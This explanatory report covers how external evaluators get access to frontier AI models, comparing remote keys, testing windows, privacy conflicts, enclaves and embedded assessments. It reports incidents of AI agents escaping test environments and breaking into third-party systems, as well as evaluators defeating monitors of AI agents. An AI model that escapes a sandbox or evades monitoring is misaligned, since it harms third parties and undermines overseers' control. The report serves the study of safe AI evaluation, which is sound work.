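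People who want wider access worry most about false negatives, in which a test misses a capability the model has. Refusals can cause false negatives, as they would have for Claude Opus 4 if SecureBio had marked refusals as wrong answers. Too little testing can also cause them. Charnock and colleagues point out that an evaluator who can only send prompts cannot cover the vast range of possible inputs, so the result depends on which prompts the evaluator tries. A developer that trusts a low score may release the model with too few safeguards, giving every customer the capability the test missed.

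In 2024, Stephen Casper and colleagues argued that black-box methods were unreliable for finding jailbreaks and backdoors (hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers). They also described how a developer could grant deeper access safely, using technical, physical and legal safeguards that keep the weights on its own servers.

Wider access can also make evaluators less likely to overstate a danger, because it can give them time to repeat a test and let them see how the developer ran its own. They can check the developer's published results too, which makes it harder for it to report only its best runs.

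OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) illustrates how a short test can give false reassurance. CAISI tested the security of ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on websites for a user. Early access helped CAISI learn how the system was built, and it later found two vulnerabilities. The team first thought that OpenAI's other protections made the vulnerabilities useless to an attacker. After further analysis, it found a way past those protections, and the resulting attack worked about half the time. If CAISI had stopped at its first conclusion, OpenAI would have had little reason to treat the flaws as urgent. An evaluator testing a model for dangerous knowledge could also reach a reassuring conclusion too early.

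Developers accept much of this reasoning. Anthropic said in August that it reduces safeguards for cyber evaluators so they can measure a model's capabilities accurately. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company says it wants to close the gap between what evaluators and developers understand about the developers' systems.

### The case for narrower access

Each additional evaluator with access to a developer's API is another place where a key could leak. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) notes that remote testing often requires developers to expose credentials over the internet. The developer then depends on the evaluator's security as well as its own. The paper describes the danger as greatest for interfaces that expose a model's internals, because a thief might use them to remove safety controls or extract the weights.

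Developers also want to protect information. Anthropic says that some information relevant to its safety work could help malicious actors, and that some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power or training. An evaluator who works for several developers could unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, fearing for their trade secrets. Outsiders usually can't tell whether a restriction protects the public or the company's lead over its rivals.

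An invented example shows why a developer might stop after a few evaluators. Suppose each evaluator has a 50% chance of finding a dangerous capability and a 2% chance of losing a key, and that these events are independent. Adding a second evaluator raises the chance that somebody finds the capability from 50% to 75%, and the chance of a lost key from 2% to about 4%. Adding a sixth raises the chance of a discovery by 1.6 percentage points and the chance of a lost key by 1.8.

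The example assumes that all the evaluators do the same work. If five organisations test cyberattacks and the sixth tests biology, the sixth may be the only one able to find a biological danger. The two mistakes also differ in scale. A thief with a lost key has the capability until someone revokes the key, whereas a missed capability may reach all the developer's customers, though with the ordinary safeguards in place.

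### Testing windows

The effect of restricted access is clearest in how much time evaluators get. Under the EU Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most model evaluations. Charnock and colleagues found that external evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 had about a week. For Sonnet 4.5, AISI and Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in models, had even less time. SecureBio's week with GPT-5.5 suggests that short windows were still common in April 2026. Because the 20-day guideline applies to most evaluations rather than all of them, one short test doesn't prove that a developer has broken its commitments.

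In a week, evaluators can run existing benchmarks and try basic prompts. They usually can't design a new test, build the software that lets a model act as an agent on an unfamiliar task, or repeat runs that failed for technical reasons. A short test can therefore show that a model is dangerous, but finding no danger is only weak evidence that the model is safe.

Longer tests have costs for developers. Staff have to supervise the evaluators for longer, and the release may slip.

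A longer test also keeps the evaluator's access open for longer. If the evaluator uses a plain API key, a thief who copies it on the second day of a four-week test has almost four weeks to use it. Let *h* be the small chance per day that someone steals the key, *T* the length of the test in days, and *D* the number of days before someone notices a theft and revokes the key. If the developer closes the account when the test ends, then for *D* no greater than *T*:

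expected days of stolen access ≈ *h* × (*D* × *T* − *D*² ÷ 2)

If nobody notices a theft before the test ends, *D* equals *T* and the formula reduces to *h* × *T*² ÷ 2. A one-week test then gives 24.5*h* and a four-week test 392*h*, or 16 times as much. The longer test gives thieves four times as many days to steal and, on average, four times as long to use what they take.

If the evaluator notices within a day, the figures fall to 6.5*h* for the one-week test and 27.5*h* for the four-week test. A four-week test with one-day detection is about as risky as a one-week test with no detection, so developers have good reason to ask for better monitoring before they shorten a test. Tokens that expire within the hour also help, because a copied token soon stops working even if the evaluator's permission lasts four weeks.

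### The pause of summer 2026

Some outside testing stopped in the summer of 2026. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that Claude models, running without cyber safeguards, had broken into real systems from a third party's misconfigured test environment. It paused external cyber evaluations of its pre-release models and had resumed them by 31 August under the new conditions for partners. It paused its internal cyber evaluations only "briefly", so for part of the summer Anthropic's own staff were apparently the only people testing these models' cyber abilities.

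Anthropic has not given the exact dates of its pause in outside cyber evaluations or said which tests it delayed, so outsiders can't measure its effect. During the same period, it paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, which implies that other training continued. Models may therefore have changed while no outside cyber evaluator could examine them.

Anthropic said the incidents happened because it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Its own checks were also weakest in outside testing. It had monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Stolen keys played no part in the pause, and none of the controls on keys would have prevented the incidents.

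The new conditions improve outside tests in some ways and limit them in others. Evaluators now have to confirm that a model can in principle solve each challenge, which prevents a broken task from making the model look weaker than it is. But they must also let the model look for ways out of the sandbox, ideally "at length", before the evaluation starts. In a one-week window, that would leave less time for testing. The default ban on internet access also rules out tasks that need it, unless Anthropic agrees to an exception.

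### Who can meet a high security standard

Much of the cost of security is the same for a small evaluator as for a large one. If an audit, a monitoring system and a private network together cost a hypothetical $300,000 a year, an organisation with 100 staff would pay $3,000 per person, while a team of five would pay $60,000 each. The small team might be unable to afford access even if it knows more about a particular danger.

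Government institutes have an advantage because they can draw on the state's existing security staff and vetting, and on knowledge that few private groups can match. OpenAI cites governments' national security expertise as one reason it works with CAISI and AISI. But a state institute answers to a government, and Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free from political as well as commercial influence.

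Strict standards may also reduce the risk of theft less than developers expect. If only a few organisations qualify, each holds access to several developers' models and becomes a more attractive target, as METR was in the spring of 2026.

Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme with several tiers of certificate, which could let a specialist prove its security once instead of negotiating with each developer. Developers can also have evaluators work on company premises, where the developer's own security applies, though this creates other problems for the evaluators' independence.

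### What each side wants to keep private

The developer wants to know that evaluators are behaving properly, and evaluators want to keep their questions and results to themselves. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, express this conflict with sets. Let P_M be what the model's owner wants to keep private and R_E what the evaluator needs from the owner. Let P_E be what the evaluator wants to keep private and R_M what the owner needs from the evaluator. A mutual privacy problem exists when both pairs overlap:

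P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅ and P_E ∩ R_M ≠ ∅

Some of what the developer wants to protect is also what the evaluator needs, including helpful-only models, training data and model internals. The conflict in the other direction is less direct. The developer doesn't need the test questions the evaluator wants to keep private, but it does need to know that the evaluator is staying within the agreed limits. The obvious way to find out is to log and read the requests, which exposes the questions.

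Evaluators have several reasons to keep their tests secret. If their questions end up in the training data, a later model may score well because it has seen the answers. Questions about cyberattacks or weapons may also be dangerous. A developer that knows how an evaluator calculates scores can raise them without making the model safer. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with Volkswagen, whose cars had software that recognised an official emissions test and changed how the engine ran. An AI developer wouldn't need such software, because it usually knows when outsiders are testing and controls the servers that answer them.

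Concern about leaks has already affected how people test models. The creators of ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that measures reasoning, did not run OpenAI's o3 on their fully private questions. They used a "semi-private" set because any question they send through a company's API could leak.

Bucknall and colleagues doubt that an evaluator could verify zero data retention, which would otherwise seem to be a solution. Evaluators also have little power to demand anything better, because testing is mostly voluntary and a developer that dislikes their terms can refuse to take part.

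Some people think developers should see more of what evaluators do. In 2023 Anthropic's staff wrote that they could have helped METR, then called ARC, find more concerning behaviour if they had known more about its methods. Bucknall and colleagues reply that the developer could instead give the evaluator more information about the model. The evaluator may then waste time rediscovering what the developer already knows, but it keeps its independence. The better approach probably depends on the test. A team that attacks safeguards with widely known methods loses little by showing its work, but a benchmark with secret questions may become useless once the developer has read them.

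An evaluator may be able to reassure the developer without showing it the test questions. Anthropic's August conditions require evaluators to run a monitor that stops any run that exceeds the test's permitted scope. If the evaluator operates the monitor and reports only violations, the developer doesn't have to read anything else, but it does have to trust the reports.

Bucknall and colleagues suggest a neutral intermediary that sees the whole evaluation and tells the developer and the testers only what each needs to know. This requires no new technology, but developers would have to give up some control, and the intermediary would hold both sides' secrets.

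### Testing without a remote key

In the simplest alternative to a remote key, outsiders design a test and the developer's staff run it. Charnock, Williams and colleagues report that Apollo Research has suggested this as a first step towards outside testing of models during training. No credential leaves the developer, and the evaluator needs little security of its own. But the developer sees the questions, and the evaluator has to trust the developer to use the right model and make a real effort. To investigate a strange answer, the evaluator has to ask for another run.

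Cryptography could make such tests easier to trust. A zero-knowledge proof lets one party show that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the secret data it used, so a developer could prove a result without exposing its model. But according to Bucknall and colleagues, existing proposals assume that the developer can see the whole audit, so they don't protect the evaluator's privacy.

Secure enclaves are meant to protect both the developer and the evaluator. An enclave is an isolated part of a computer chip that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read. The developer would load its model, the evaluator would load its questions, and only the agreed results would come out. Trask and colleagues demonstrated a version of this in 2024, but it could run only benchmarks, and the evaluator had to learn the model's architecture. Charnock and colleagues add that both parties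 had to be online at the same time. An agent that attacks a simulated network for 15 hours would be much harder to run this way than a list of questions.

### Embedded assessments

An embedded assessment usually takes place in the developer's offices and gives evaluators almost as much access to systems, documents and staff as an employee has. The developer can require its own laptops, escorts and locked rooms, so evaluators don't have to take an API key away with them. European Central Bank inspections offer a precedent, because inspectors work in a lockable room and can read the bank's relevant systems but not change them.

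METR carried out the first such assessment of an AI developer in March 2026. One METR staff member spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to defeat part of the system that monitors the company's own AI agents and, according to METR, found several new vulnerabilities. METR described one as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, so a remote tester would probably have missed it. The exercise was small, and METR does not mention testing whether staff acted on the monitor's warnings in time.

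In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI then let METR and Redwood Research, two non-profits that study AI safety, investigate the accident on site. They planned to spend two days there but spent six, because OpenAI agreed to two more visits after early versions of their report exposed gaps in the data. The data included about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million messages that the agents had posted to one another.

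Charnock, Williams and colleagues describe serious limits to the investigation. The evaluators could not query the model involved or directly inspect the relevant infrastructure data. They also had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which were often unreliable and used about $400,000 in API credits. Being on site helped the evaluators ask for missing evidence but did not guarantee that they got it.

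METR and Redwood also ran what appears to be a separate pilot at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August. Soni and Mehraj report in *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* that each organisation sent one researcher, that OpenAI staff accompanied them, and that they worked on OpenAI laptops that never left the building. The researchers found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI received a 61-page report. The public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information, and the evaluators were not free to say independently what it had removed. OpenAI said it had fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not checked this. These arrangements protected OpenAI's secrets well but left outsiders with little evidence to judge.

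Terms have since improved in some places. Under an October agreement, six METR employees have desks and company hardware at Anthropic, and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture remain off limits. According to Reuters, Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. It can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR can challenge these publicly without revealing the redacted material. SecureBio has a lower tier of access at Anthropic and needs the company's approval to publish.

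OpenAI announced its own programme with four outside organisations in November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will work at OpenAI for four months and may publicly explain the limits on its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's tests for behaviours such as deception.

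Critics said the programme gave assessors too little access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal chat, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that this kind of work has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but thought the programme fell short of the "employee-level access" that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised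 in September.

Some of these limits exist for security reasons. Internal chat mixes safety matters with personal information and business plans, and evaluators on site may overhear things unrelated to their work. Evaluators keep what they have learned after a developer revokes their access, so Charnock, Williams and colleagues suggest a cooling-off period before an evaluator can join a competitor. The United States has a similar rule for certain senior bank examiners, who for one year may not take paid work from institutions they have supervised. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists cooling-off periods among its protocols.

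Working inside a company for months may make evaluators reluctant to criticise it. Charnock, Williams and colleagues still prefer a continuous presence to occasional visits, because a developer's internal systems change quickly and findings soon go out of date. To counter the reluctance, they recommend that the evaluators' co-workers outside the company periodically review the findings.

### The four arrangements compared

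The ratings below are judgements based on the evidence above. No published study has compared the arrangements on the same model.

| Arrangement | Security | Depth | Independence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote API | A credential leaves the developer, though controls can limit a theft | Prompts and outputs, sometimes with fine-tuning or log-probabilities | Evaluators run their own tests, but the developer may be able to read them | Moderate, mostly for the evaluator's security |
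| Tests designed by outsiders and run by the developer | No credential leaves | Limited to the test as written | Weak, since the developer sees the questions and reports the results | Low for the evaluator, some staff time for the developer |
| Secure enclave | Could protect both sides' secrets | Only benchmarks so far | Potentially strong | High until the technology matures |
| Embedded assessment | Access stays on the developer's premises and devices, but people leave with knowledge | Greatest, including internal systems and staff | Depends on who controls access and publication | High for both sides |

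Embedded assessments don't replace remote tests. Charnock, Williams and colleagues note that testing a finished model before release typically requires only API access, and they recommend embedding mainly for questions about how a developer uses and monitors its own models. Moving a secret benchmark on site could even leave the evaluator worse off, because the questions would then be stored on the developer's laptop. Developers that want independent tests of dangerous capabilities will therefore probably keep issuing remote credentials, and can reserve embedding for work that would otherwise expose a model's internals over the internet.
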